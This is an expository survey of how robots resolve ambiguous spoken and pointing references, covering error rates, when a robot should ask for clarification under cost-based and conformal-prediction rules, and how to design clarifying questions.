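Sometimes the robot chooses the right object but grasps the wrong part. In *Gaze2Act*, Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a humanoid robot that takes its target from the user's gaze, recorded by smart glasses. They ran 50 trials per task and scored whether the robot had the right target separately from whether it finished the task.

The robot was right about the object in 93.0% of trials on average, but about the part in only 80.4%. With a hammer, it was right 80% of the time for the handle, 76% for the head and 70% for the neck, which is small and close to other graspable parts. With a cup, it was right 90% of the time when it had to hand the cup over and 86% when it had to pour. A wrong part can matter as much as a wrong object. For example, if a robot holds a knife by the handle while passing it to someone, that person has to take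 it by the blade.

Robots also act when the requested object is missing. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a simulated test in which researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, then asked the robot for it. The robot closed its gripper on the air where the bottle usually stood. When the bottle was there but the instruction was a meaningless string of letters, the robot still put the bottle in the basket.

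In a real kitchen, another object could easily be in that familiar place. A modular robot can make a similar mistake if its candidates don't include the object the speaker means.

A robot can also do more than it was asked. When Fang and colleagues asked π0.5 to put an apple on a tray, it often added a banana, because it had learned to place one after the other.

### How errors add up

If a robot resolves both references in "put that there" with the 83% accuracy of Lu and colleagues' system, and the errors are independent, the results are:

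- both right: 0.83 × 0.83 = 69%
- one right and one wrong: 2 × 0.83 × 0.17 = 28%
- both wrong: 0.17 × 0.17 = 3%

The errors may not be independent. If they always occur together, for example because poor lighting spoils both references, the robot could get both right up to 83% of the time. If they never coincide, it gets both right 66% of the time. Independence matters less here than the accuracy of each reference. But the chance of success falls quickly in longer tasks. Three such commands in a row contain six references, and if the errors are independent, the robot would get all six right only 33% of the time.

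Accuracy falls further in natural conversation, where one request can contain two references. Deichler's example, "put the cup on that one", combines a noun phrase ("the cup") with a vaguer form ("that one"). In crowded virtual rooms, Deichler measured accuracies of 45.2% and 23.3% for these two types. At those rates, a robot would get both right about one time in ten.

A robot can resolve two references with high accuracy when the user can indicate each one precisely. Zuo and colleagues' robot identified both targets correctly in 96% of trials when it had to put bread in a bowl, and in 88% when it had to put a paper ball in a bin. If the errors were independent and equally common for both targets, it resolved each reference correctly about 98% of the time in the first task and 94% in the second.

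Errors may also become more common later in a task. When Fang and colleagues asked the robot to pick up the Sprite or the Fanta, it went for the wrong drink in one of 20 trials. When it had to move a cup before pouring one of the same drinks, it went for the wrong one in five of 20. With so few trials, some of that increase could be due to chance.

### Noticing and correcting a mistake

A person watching the robot may see the arm heading for the wrong cup and try to correct it. Zuo and colleagues tested a similar case. After the robot had started moving towards one object, the user looked at another and said a keyword to select it. The robot completed the task with the new target in 14 of 30 trials. Two other systems, which identified the new target from words, succeeded in four and five trials.

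The users in these trials were changing their minds, not correcting a misunderstanding, but the robot has to do the same thing in both cases. If more than half of such corrections fail, a user also needs a reliable way to stop the robot. Stopping is easier to get right than redirecting because the robot doesn't have to identify a referent.

Delay makes a wrong referent harder to correct. The system in *GIVE* takes about 3.4 seconds to compute a batch of movements and 3.2 seconds to carry it out. If these steps run one after the other, a user who points again just after the robot has captured an image could wait more than six seconds before the robot looks at the new gesture, and by then the robot may already be holding the wrong object.

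These trials mostly show what robots do, not how users react. *DeicticVLA*, for instance, doesn't compare how many corrections people made or how much effort each way of giving instructions took, and leaves both to a future user study.

Some mistakes are probably much easier to notice than others. Someone who asked for a cup will notice straight away if the robot brings a bottle. But if two white cups look the same and only one is clean, the user may not notice that they got the wrong one until they drink from it. The objects a robot confuses most easily are often the ones people struggle most to tell apart too.

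### Which mistakes can be undone

The same misresolution can be trivial or serious, depending on what the robot does next. The following hypothetical cases run roughly from the least to the most serious:

| Wrong action | How to undo it | When it becomes permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches the wrong cup | The robot takes it back | If the cup breaks |
| Puts a cup in the wrong place | Someone finds it and moves it | If it falls or spills |
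| Pours the wrong drink | Nobody can unpour it, but the person can get another | Immediately |
| Throws away the wrong paper | Someone takes it out of the bin | When someone empties the bin |
| Hands over the wrong medicine | The person gives it back | When the person takes it |

A mistake that can be undone may still be more dangerous than one that can't. Pouring the wrong drink is permanent but usually does little harm. If a robot hands someone the wrong medicine, the mistake is easy to reverse for a minute or so, but after that it could cause serious harm. The person has to notice the mistake in time to prevent that harm, and someone who trusts the robot may not read the label.

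How a robot carries out an action also affects whether people can reverse it. If a robot puts paper in an empty tray for someone to check instead of shredding it, people have more time to recover it. A robot can also use a reversible action to gather information. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) describes a robot that picks up an object it is unsure about and holds it to the camera for a closer look. This is reasonable with a cup, but not with something fragile or an open container of hot liquid.

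Public incident records are a poor way to find out how often misread gestures cause harm. Someone filing a report might write that a robot spilled a drink or knocked someone's hand, but not what the person had pointed at. An investigator can't check the gesture if nobody saved the video, and there may be no record of which object an end-to-end model chose. Users may also blame their own pointing, and few people would report that a robot brought the wrong cup.

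The categories researchers use for robot failures can hide the cause. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) sorts failures into ten groups, and one group covers both failing to find a proper place for an object and putting it in the wrong place. To trace harm to a misread gesture, an investigator would need the camera images, the words and their timing, the possible referents the robot considered, and the one it chose.

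## When a robot should ask before acting

A robot that isn't sure which white cup the speaker means can ask before it moves. Asking every time would prevent most wrong actions, but it would also make the robot slow and tiresome to use. So the robot has to weigh the delay and annoyance of a question against how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do.

### The basic rule

Suppose the robot's best candidate has probability *p* of being right. Success is worth *R*, a wrong action carries a penalty of *L*, and a question carries a penalty of *C* for the delay and interruption. Assume for now that the answer always identifies the object the speaker means.

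1. If the robot acts at once, it succeeds with probability *p* and makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*. The expected value is *pR* − (1 − *p*)*L*.
2. If it asks first, it is sure to succeed but pays for the question. The value is *R* − *C*.
3. Asking is better when *R* − *C* is greater than *pR* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which simplifies to *C* < (1 − *p*)(*R* + *L*).

The right-hand side is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the difference in value between a success and a mistake. That difference is *R* + *L* because the robot misses the gain from a success and also incurs the loss from the mistake.

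With *R* = 1 and *p* = 0.95, a question is worth asking if the penalty for asking is below 0.05 when a wrong action does no harm (*L* = 0), or below 0.55 when *L* = 10. A robot that is 95% sure should therefore probably fetch the cup without asking, but check before it hands over medicine.

Under this rule, the robot should act without asking when its belief is at least *p* = 1 − *C*/(*R* + *L*). If the penalty for asking is *C* = 0.2, this threshold is 0.80 when *L* = 0, 0.90 when *L* = 1 and 0.98 when *L* = 10.

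*Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses a similar trade-off to model how people choose between acting and asking. It predicts that uncertainty should matter most when mistakes have serious consequences. The same is true of the rule, because it multiplies 1 − *p* by *R* + *L*.

To apply the rule, one part of the robot needs both *p* and *L*. A planner that receives only the chosen object lacks *p*, and a program that only resolves references can't estimate *L* because it has no information about whether the robot is about to move the cup or pour boiling water into it.

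### When an answer doesn't settle the matter

Answers can be vague or wrong, and the robot can misunderstand them. If the robot would be right with probability *r* after asking, it should ask when *C* < (*r* − *p*)(*R* + *L*).

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) works through a case like this, in which a simulated robot has failed at a task and must either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. The penalty is 1 for the right repair, a further 10 for a wrong repair and 3 for a question. A script plays the person, naming the true cause 80% of the time, giving an unhelpful reply 15% and naming a wrong cause 5%.

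If the answers were perfect, the robot should ask whenever its own diagnosis had less than a 70% chance of being right. With these imperfect answers, the threshold falls to 59%. It also depends heavily on the penalty for asking a question. The threshold is 82% with a penalty of 1 and 24% with a penalty of 6, and with a penalty of 10 the robot should never ask.

Even a true answer may not help if the robot can't interpret it. Pathak and Krishna gave models natural replies, such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", instead of ones that named the cause. For two of the four models tested this way, accuracy after the answer dropped, from about 79% to 54% in one and from about 77% to 48% in the other.

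"Put that there" raises a different problem, because one question usually settles only one of the two referents. Suppose the robot is 83% sure of each and the errors are independent, so it has a 69% chance of getting both right. Asking about "that" raises this chance to 83%, and then asking about "there" raises it to 100%. If *R* = 1, *L* = 0 and each question subtracts 0.15 from the payoff, a robot that looks only one question ahead won't ask the first, because the gain is only 0.14. Asking both questions would still be slightly better than asking neither, since together they add 0.31 and subtract 0.30.

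### Choosing a yes/no question

Lu and colleagues built a version of the rule into MIGU, which gets its belief by combining a VLM's confidence with the geometry of the pointing hand. The robot can ask one yes/no question:

1. It keeps the most likely candidates until their beliefs add up to at least 90%, drops the rest and rescales the beliefs to sum to one.
2. It values acting now at *R* times the belief in the best candidate.
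3. A VLM checks each remaining candidate against a fixed list of attributes, such as colour, size and relative position. Any attribute that only some candidates have can become a question, unless the speaker has already mentioned it.
4. For each question, the robot works out what it would believe after a "yes" and after a "no". It averages the value of acting in the two cases, weighted by how likely each answer is, and subtracts the cost of the question.
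5. If the best question is worth more than acting now, the robot asks it, and then acts on the answer.

In the step 4 calculation, the best question is one that separates the two most likely candidates, and it is worth asking if it costs less than *R* times the belief in the second. A question splits the candidates into a "yes" group and a "no" group, and after the answer the robot picks the most likely candidate in the group that remains. The current favourite is already the most likely candidate in one group, so asking raises the robot's chance of choosing correctly by its belief in the most likely candidate in the other. This increase is largest when that candidate is the second most likely overall.

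In one demonstration, a person asked for one of several bottles, and the robot gave the two leading candidates probabilities of 0.54 and 0.41. These add up to 0.95, so the robot drops the other bottles and rescales the two probabilities to 0.57 and 0.43. If *R* is the reward for choosing the right bottle and *C* is the penalty for asking, acting at once is worth 0.57*R*, and asking a question that tells the two bottles apart is worth *R* − *C*. The robot should ask if *C* is less than 0.43*R*, and it did ask in the demonstration.

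The rule gives a wrong action zero reward but no loss, which is the same as setting *L* to 0. This made no difference with the bottles, because the belief was so evenly split that asking was worthwhile as long as the penalty for asking was reasonably small. It would matter with beliefs of 0.85 and 0.10, which rescale to 0.89 and 0.11. If *R* = 1 and the penalty for asking were 0.2, a robot using MIGU wouldn't ask. If a wrong action had a loss of 10, asking would be worthwhile with any penalty up to about 1.2.

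Adding a loss to the formula would not fully solve this, because step 1 cuts every other candidate when the robot's belief in the best one is 0.90 or more. The robot then has nothing to ask about, so it acts whatever the stakes. By the basic rule, a robot with *p* = 0.90 and *L* = 10 should accept a penalty of up to 1.1 for asking.

Lu and colleagues also assume that the answer is truthful and matches the VLM's list of attributes. If the VLM has labeled the wrong bottle as tall, an honest "yes" to "is it the tall one?" makes the robot certain of the wrong bottle. The same can happen if the speaker meant a bottle the robot had dropped from its list of candidates.

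Lu and colleagues ran eight tasks three times each on a wheeled humanoid robot. Planning succeeded in 20 of the 24 trials without questions and 22 with them, a difference that could easily be luck. Combining words and gesture made a much larger difference, since the robot succeeded in only 11 trials with the VLM's confidence alone and 10 with the geometry alone. The comparison doesn't count the questions the robot asked, so it doesn't show whether any were unnecessary.

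### What one question adds to "bring me that"

Oyama and colleagues used a larger set of commands to measure how much asking a question helps. Their system, MIEL, scores each object using the speaker's words, the pointing direction and the region that the Japanese demonstrative suggests. It ran on a household robot in a mock home, with a map of 114 objects.

The researchers wrote 30 detailed commands in Japanese, such as "bring me that stuffed pig". They then removed detail from each in two steps, first to "bring me that doll" and then to "bring me that", which made 90 commands in all. For each command, the system gave GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, the images and probabilities of the five most likely objects. GPT-4o either chose one or asked the speaker a single question and tried again. If it still couldn't choose, the system added the speaker's answer to the command, scored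 all the objects again and chose the one with the highest score.

For comparison, a person stood where the robot had been and guessed the object, first without asking anything and then with a question allowed. The table shows how often the first choice was right:

| Command | Robot, no question | Robot, one question | Person, no question | Person, question allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bring me that stuffed pig" | 53% | 63% | 97% | 100% |
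| "Bring me that doll" | 40% | 60% | 93% | 100% |
| "Bring me that" | 13% | 37% | 67% | 93% |
| All 90 commands | 36% | 53% | 86% | 98% |

The question helped most when the words gave the least information. But for "bring me that", it reduced the robot's errors only from 26 to 19 out of 30, while people's errors fell from ten to two. The robot gained less than it might have for several reasons:

- **It asked poor questions.** When GPT-4o couldn't narrow down the object, it kept asking "What is the object used for?". If the candidates are two cups, the answer doesn't help.
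- **The right object was often missing from the list.** Before the question, it was among the system's top five for only 47% of the "bring me that" commands. Even a perfect choice from those five would have been right less than half the time. Scoring the objects again after the answer could bring a missing object back, but the top five still contained the right one only 63% of the time.
- **It could ask only once.** Oyama and colleagues set this limit to save time and avoid bothering the user.

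In the first row of the table, where speakers said "that stuffed pig" from the start, the robot was right 53% of the time without asking anything. This suggests that a question that got the speaker to describe the object would probably have done about as well, instead of reaching 37%.

The robot was also at a disadvantage because it used pointing but not gaze, which Oyama and colleagues suggest may have helped the people. In another test, the speaker was out of the robot's view. The robot successfully turned towards the voice to see the gesture every time, so its accuracy stayed at 53%. When the researchers switched off the turning, accuracy fell to 32%, even though the robot could still ask questions.

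### Asking too often or too rarely

*Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback* (Whitney, Rosen and colleagues, 2017) compared a robot that never asks with one that always asks and one that asks selectively. Two identical bowls, two identical markers and two identical spoons lay on a table. The robot could wait for more speech or pointing, pick an item, or point at one and ask "this one?".

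The selective robot planned its actions using a reward of 10 for the right item and penalties of 12.5 for a wrong item, 6 for a question and 1 for waiting. If a question would settle the choice between two items, under the basic rule the robot should ask when it is less than 73% sure of the likelier one (1 − 6/22.5). Whitney and colleagues started from how many seconds each action took and adjusted the values for speed and accuracy, so they don't measure harm to the user. Unlike MIGU, their model allowed for a 1% chance that a reply was misleading.

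Sixteen people each made 54 requests, 18 for each way of asking. For half of the requests, the items were 45 cm apart and the person stood 1.2 metres away. For the other half, the items were 15 cm apart, identical items were next to each other, and the person stood 3.2 metres away.

With the items close together, the selective robot was 11.1 percentage points more accurate than the one that never asked, and not significantly slower. It was also about a second faster than the robot that always asked. With the items far apart, all three were right more than 97% of the time, but always asking added 3.3 seconds to each request.

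When the items were close together, the robot that always asked was slightly less accurate on average than the one that asked selectively, although the difference was not significant. Each question added another chance of a speech recognition error, and the recogniser repeatedly mistook "yes" for "hand". A robot that never asked could only wait when it was unsure, and the person didn't realise that it needed more information.

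Six of the 16 users came to believe that the robot understood phrases like "to the left of", because its questions hid the fact that it didn't. This makes the robot more pleasant to use, but it could also lead people to rely on instructions that the robot can't interpret.

Whether selective asking is best depends on the stakes. Suppose a robot receives 100 commands and would get 83 right without asking. On 80 clear commands its belief in the best candidate is 0.95, and on 20 unclear ones it is 0.35. If these beliefs are accurate, *R* = 1, and a question costs 0.2 and always settles the matter, the total value is:

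| Policy | Questions | Wrong actions | Value if *L* = 0 | Value if *L* = 1 | Value if *L* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 17 | 83 | 66 | −87 |
| Ask about the unclear commands | 20 | 4 | 92 | 88 | 52 |
| Always ask | 100 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Always asking is the worst policy when mistakes are minor, but it becomes the best when they are serious, because even the 5% risk of a mistake on a clear command then outweighs the inconvenience of a question.

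General-purpose models tend to ask too rarely when left to decide for themselves. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested models that had to place pieces by following instructions of varying ambiguity. GPT-5.5 asked for clarification in 6.2% of turns with images and 8.8% of turns with text, while GPT-4.1 asked in 3.5% and 1.6%, respectively. The models asked more when their beliefs were more spread out, but the link was weak. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) proposes testing this with games that have a fixed set of possible targets, where it is clear whether a description fits only one of them.

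Pushing a model to ask more often can make it ask unnecessarily. In *AmbiSteer*, Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) used prompts and changes to VLMs' internal activity to make them ask for clarification or list the possible referents. The models did so more often on ambiguous questions about images, but also on clear ones. Adding a simple classifier to predict whether a question was ambiguous raised the share of questions they handled appropriately from 59.0% to 77.0%. On the other 23%, the models either guessed or asked unnecessarily.

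### KnowNo and conformal prediction

Instead of setting penalties for mistakes and questions, a designer can choose a target success rate and use past examples to determine when the robot should ask. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach for robots that plan with language models. Its method, KnowNo, uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's scores into a set of options likely to contain the right one.

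Suppose the target is 85% and the designers have 400 example commands with known answers:

1. For each example, a language model lists four possible actions. The program adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a score between 0 and 1.
2. The program calculates 1 minus the score of the correct option. This is the error score, and it is high when the model gave the correct option little credit.
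3. It sorts the 400 error scores from lowest to highest and takes number 341, which is 401 × 0.85 rounded up. Call this value *q*.
4. For a new command, it keeps every option with a score of at least 1 − *q*. If only one remains, the robot acts. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

If *q* is 0.7, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.3. If the two white cups score 0.5 and 0.4, it keeps both and asks. If they score 0.8 and 0.15, it keeps only the first and acts.

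The guarantee comes from ranking. If the new command comes from the same source as the examples, its error score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the other 400. It therefore has at least a 341 in 401 chance, just over 85%, of being no higher than *q*, in which case the correct option is in the set. The model's scores don't have to be accurate for this to work. (The simple version holds on average over possible sets of examples. Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter cut-off, so that it holds with 99% confidence for the one set they have.)

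The guarantee applies to all commands together, not separately to those on which the robot acts without asking. Suppose the robot receives 100 commands and asks about 60, always with the right option in the set, then acts on the other 40 and gets 15 wrong. It has met the 85% target, but more than a third of the actions it took without asking were mistakes. All mistakes also count equally toward the target, whether the robot hands over the wrong medicine or fetches the wrong cup.

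The guarantee lapses when any of its assumptions fails:

- New commands must resemble the examples. A robot moved to another kitchen, or to a user who says "that one" more often, needs new examples.
- The person must choose correctly when the robot asks.
- The description of the scene that the language model receives must be right. If the robot's camera misses a cup, the guarantee doesn't cover commands about it.
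- The robot must be able to carry out the chosen action.

Ren and colleagues' kitchen trials show the effect of the last condition. With a target of 85%, a mobile robot chose the right plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%. Without any help, it chose the right plan in 62% and completed the task in 51%.

To achieve this improvement, the robot asked for help in 67% of trials. A simpler method, which added options until their scores reached a fixed total, got the same share of plans right but asked in 81%. With conformal prediction, a worse model leads the robot to ask more often rather than make more mistakes. When KnowNo used GPT-3.5, which favoured certain answer letters whatever the question, it still met its target for plans but asked for help 86% of the time.

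Later work has mostly tried to reduce the number of questions:

- *Introspective Planning* (2024) has the model reason about what is ambiguous before it scores the options. At the same target success rate, KnowNo asked unnecessary questions much more often.
- *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to produce smaller sets, which also reduced how often the robot needed help.
- Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, generate possible movements, predict their outcomes and add "none of the above" to the options. If only that option remains, the robot asks a person to demonstrate the movement, because a clearer instruction wouldn't help.

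Yuan and colleagues found that a VLM's raw scores were so overconfident that conformal prediction had to include too many options in its set, so the robot asked questions too often. They had the VLM first list what the person might want and how likely each possibility was, then score the options for each. The set then contained the right options at least 85% of the time, and the robot asked fewer questions. On ambiguous instructions, clarification raised success by 15 percentage points over an uncalibrated system, a difference of only three trials out of 20 per condition.

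Conformal prediction is harder to apply to end-to-end models, which produce movements without listing options. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) compared a conformal threshold on one such model's uncertainty with a small network trained to detect when the robot needed help. During failed attempts, the threshold triggered a request for help at 11.8% of steps and the trained network at 47.2%. During successful attempts, the figures were 3.1% and 4.7%. But the network's training labels marked movements that didn't advance the task. A robot that reaches smoothly for the wrong white cup may show no sign of uncertainty, so this method could easily miss a misunderstood reference.

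### How overconfidence defeats a threshold

The basic rule works only if *p* is accurate. Suppose *R* = 1, *L* = 10 and *C* = 0.2, so the robot should act only if *p* is above 0.98. A VLM estimates *p* at 0.99 but is right just 80% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89 and asking is worth 0.80, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, much less than asking.

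A stricter threshold doesn't help if the VLM's confidence is 0.99 for everything. The robot never asks if the threshold is below 0.99 and always asks if it is higher, so in the example with 100 commands, it could no longer ask only about the unclear ones.

Overconfidence is easier to fix if the model is still more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. The designers can then use past commands to correct the numbers. They might find, for example, that the model is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.99 and 40% of the time when its confidence is 0.7. If the confidence is the same whether the model is right or wrong, they can only replace it with the model's average accuracy.

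Some VLMs' stated confidence seems to be useless. Pathak and Krishna tested six fairly small open models and found that their stated confidence did not predict whether they were right. When asked why a grasp had failed, Qwen2.5-VL gave a confidence of 50 every time. Cosmos-Reason2 gave 100 every time, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. Qwen2.5-VL chose that answer for 100% of grasp failures when it was last in the list of options, but for only 3% to 6% when it was first. Whether the model committed to a cause depended more on the layout of the prompt than on the evidence.

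The models also took no account of the penalty for asking a question. As this rose from 1 to 10, the best policy changed from always asking to never asking. Qwen2.5-VL still asked every time, and Llama-3.2 asked in only 19% to 29% of cases throughout. These tests involved diagnosing failures, not resolving references, and larger models may do better.

Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision on measured accuracy and explicit values for how bad each outcome would be, instead of on the model's confidence. A robot could do this by recording its accuracy separately for different kinds of command. Deichler's system was right about twice as often for full noun phrases as for forms like "that one". These records would give only crude estimates of *p* because they don't account for the particular scene, but with them the robot would at least ask more often after "that one".

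Another common way to estimate confidence is to ask a model the same question several times. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) tests this on written instructions that a robot could carry out, question or refuse. It sets a penalty for each kind of mistake, such as 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 5 for guessing at an ambiguous one and 1 for asking about a clear one. The program estimates how likely the instruction is to be clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, then picks the response with the lowest expected penalty. If the instruction could only be clear or ambiguous, the robot acts when it is more than 83% likely to be clear. If it could only be clear or unsafe, the threshold is 95%.

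The models gave the same answer all ten times on 74% to 98% of the instructions, depending on the model and its settings. Ten identical answers don't prove that a model is right, so the program leaves some probability for the other three possibilities by adding a small number *v* to the counts for all four. If all ten votes are for "clear" and *v* = 0.1, "clear" has a probability of 97%, and the robot acts. With *v* = 0.5, the probability is 87.5%, and the robot asks because the 4% left for "unsafe" is too risky.

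A unanimous vote is therefore a poor guide to how sure the robot should be, and the decision depends almost entirely on *v*. For two of the six combinations of model and settings, the *v* that best fitted past examples was so high that the robot never carried out even a clear instruction.

CATWAY avoids this by combining the ten votes with separate ratings of how ambiguous, impossible and risky the instruction seems, using weights learned from 432 labelled examples. On new household instructions, its average penalty was 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.83 for asking the model directly what to do and 0.57 for telling it the penalty for each mistake first. CATWAY carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions across the household test and two new settings, a factory cell and a delivery robot. But it also carried out only 72% of the clear, harmless household instructions, compared with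 92% for asking the model directly.

CATWAY's advantage shrank outside the household. In the new settings, it did significantly better in only two of the six combinations than telling the model the costs, and a conformal method similar to KnowNo's did about as well as CATWAY. Calibration learned in one setting therefore carries over only partly to others. Derner's tests also used only text, so they don't show how well the method would handle pointing gestures.

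Calibration is hardest to check for the actions where a mistake would do the most harm. With *L* = 10 and *C* = 0.2, the robot may act without asking only if its error rate is below about 2%. Showing this at the usual 95% confidence level would take about 150 commands in a row without a mistake. With *L* = 100, the limit is 0.2%, and the robot would need about 1,500. A household robot is unlikely to collect that many examples of handing over medicine, so it should ask every time before actions like this, however confident it is.

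## How a robot can check what was meant

A robot that decides to ask a question must also choose which one. Oyama and colleagues' robot could ask only one, and it often wasted it on what the object was for. People constantly check with each other what they are referring to, often with just a word or a nod. Research on how they do this suggests what a robot's check should include.

### How people settle a reference together

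Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) argue in *Referring as a collaborative process* that a speaker and listener work out together what a phrase refers to, rather than the speaker choosing the right phrase and the listener just decoding it. The speaker presents a phrase, and the listener accepts it by saying "okay", nodding or carrying on. If the listener can't accept it, the two repair or replace the phrase until both are satisfied.

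In one experiment, eight pairs of students sat on either side of a screen, each student with the same 12 abstract figures. One student described the figures so that the other could put them in the right order, and each pair did this six times. The describers used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last. One figure was first described as a person ice skating with two arms out in front, and later as "the ice skater". The listeners asked for more description on 36% of figures in the first round and 3% in the last, and the error rate was only 2%.

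Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also cite an earlier finding that people shortened their descriptions only if the listener could answer. Short phrases like "that one" therefore work partly because the listener can object, and a robot that never responds removes this safeguard.

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call this process grounding. People look for evidence until both believe the listener has understood well enough "for current purposes", and they try to keep their combined effort low. When the details matter, they check more. In a study of British calls to directory enquiries, customers repeated the phone number more than 70% of the time.

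Clark and Brennan distinguish between hearing the words and understanding what the speaker meant. A robot that answers "OK, putting that there" shows that it heard the words, but gives the speaker no evidence that it has identified the right cup.

When listeners object, they also tell the speaker what went wrong. "What?" means the listener didn't hear, "That's a toy, not a dog" means the description doesn't fit, and "Which one?" means it fits several things. A robot could make the same distinctions instead of saying "I didn't understand" every time.

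People sometimes check that one reference has been understood before moving on to the next. In one of Clark and Brennan's examples, an expert teaching someone to assemble a pump describes a spout, waits for "okay", and then says where to put it. A robot could similarly light up the cup it has selected as soon as it hears "that", so the speaker can correct it before saying "there".

### Why "Do you mean the cup?" settles nothing

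Suppose the speaker has pointed vaguely across the table. The robot's belief is 0.50 for the blue cup, 0.25 for the left white cup, 0.20 for the right white cup and 0.05 for the green one. If the answers are truthful, different questions help by different amounts:

| Question | What the answer does | Chance of then picking the right cup |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you mean the cup?" | "Yes" fits all four cups | 50% |
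| "Do you mean the white cup?" | "Yes" leaves two cups, and so does "no" | 75% |
| "Do you mean the blue one on the left?" | "Yes" leaves one cup, "no" leaves three | 75% |
| "The blue one, a white one or the green one?" | Leaves one cup, or two if the answer is "white" | 80% |

When there are several cups, a robot that asks "Do you mean the cup?" learns nothing, because the answer is "yes" whichever one the speaker means. The question may even mislead the speaker into thinking that the robot knows which cup to take. If the robot asks "The blue one on the left?" instead, a "yes" identifies the cup, and after a "no" the robot can ask about the white cups.

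If the robot adds "on the left" when describing the cup, the speaker has another chance to notice if it has the wrong object, even when only one cup is blue. Since they face each other across the table, the robot should say "on your left".

As with MIGU, the best yes/no question separates the two most likely candidates. If those are the two white cups, the robot should ask about position instead of colour.

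### Seven ways to check

A robot can also check without asking a question in words. Each kind of check can catch some mistakes and miss others:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it costs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question ("Which one?") | An object the robot hadn't considered | The speaker has to think of a description | The answer may be as vague as the request |
| Yes/no question about a feature | Whether the speaker means the object with that feature | A short exchange | The robot may have the feature wrong |
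| Naming the object | Whether the robot has the right kind of thing | Very little | The wrong object of the right kind |
| Pointing or looking at it | Which object the robot has chosen, whatever it calls it | Time, and the speaker has to watch | The speaker may misread the gesture |
| Highlighting it | The exact object or area | A projector or display | What the robot will do with it |
| Announcing the action and pausing | The planned action as well as the object | A delay every time | Silence may not mean agreement |
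| Accepting correction while moving | Any mistake the speaker notices | Nothing, unless the robot is wrong | Mistakes the speaker notices too late |

An honest answer to a spoken check can mislead a robot that has labelled the objects wrongly, as with MIGU's question about the tall bottle. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* gives the example of a robot that confuses disinfectant with hairspray. The speaker would say "yes" to "do you mean the disinfectant?", but would see the mistake if the robot pointed at the can.

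### Experiments with questions

*Interactive Visual Grounding of Referring Expressions for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) tested descriptive questions with a system called INGRESS. When a request such as "pick up the cup" was ambiguous, the robot chose one of the possible objects and asked a question such as "do you mean this red cup?". Eight people used this robot and could answer freely, for example "no, the cup on the left". Another eight could answer only "yes" or "no" to a robot that pointed at objects and asked "do you mean this object?".

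INGRESS needed 1.16 questions on average, compared with 1.91 for the other robot. People rated it 4.4 out of 5 for making clear what information it needed, compared with 1.6 for the other robot. The target was always an object other than the robot's first choice, so the study measured how quickly people could correct a mistake. The study can't separate the benefit of the robot's descriptions from the benefit of letting people answer in full.

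About 79% of the corrections followed the robot's wording. If it asked about the apple "on the bottom right", people answered with "the top left", and a few said they wouldn't otherwise have used such phrases. Robots could use this tendency to steer people towards words the robots can interpret, so one that can't reliably tell left from right shouldn't use those words in its questions.

*INVIGORATE* (2021) extended this approach to piles of objects, where the target might be out of sight. The robot could ask about an object, pick it up, or clear things away to look underneath. It fetched the right object in 83 of 100 cases and asked an average of 0.65 questions per case, while a system that took the best match succeeded in 68. Without questions, INVIGORATE's success rate fell by about 17%, mostly because it took the wrong object. A version that did not store earlier answers and views asked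 the most questions.

INVIGORATE still made some mistakes without asking. In one case, the speaker wanted a black remote control that was partly hidden. The robot gave it a very low score, detected no ambiguity, and took a white one instead.

Asking about one object at a time is slow when there are many. With eight equally likely objects, finding the right one this way takes 4.4 questions on average, but it takes three if each question halves the number left. *Interactive Robotic Grasping with Attribute-Guided Disambiguation* (Yang, Lou and Choi, 2022) describes a robot that first asks about colour or location, as in "what is the color of your target, red or yellow?". The robot can also point and ask "do you mean this one?", for example when colour and location aren't enough.

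In 70 trials with eight to ten objects on a table, the robots compared as follows:

| Method | Right object | Average questions |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 45.7% | none |
| Pointing questions only | 81.4% | 3.20 |
| Colour, location and pointing questions | 91.4% | 2.03 |

Yang and colleagues give the robot a reward of 1 for choosing the right object and a penalty of 1 for choosing a wrong one. The penalty is 0.1 for asking about colour or location, and 0.3 for asking by pointing, which takes longer. Under the basic act-or-ask rule, if a question would settle the choice, asking about colour or location is worthwhile when the robot's belief in its best guess is below 0.95, but pointing is worthwhile only when that belief is below 0.85.

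### Questions that people find easy to answer

A question can divide the candidates well and still be hard to answer. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, combined both considerations. A VLM lists each object's colour, size, shape, text, material and illustrations. The program then chooses the attribute with the highest information gain:

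IG(*a*) = *H*(*C*) − *H*(*C* | *a*)

*H*(*C*) is the entropy of the candidates before the question, and *H*(*C* | *a*) is the average entropy after an answer about attribute *a*. With two white cups, a blue one and a green one, all equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If the robot asks about colour, half the time the answer is "white", which leaves 1 bit. Any other answer identifies the cup and leaves 0 bits. The average remaining entropy is therefore 0.5 bits, and the gain is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits. If all four cups are the same size, asking about size gains nothing.

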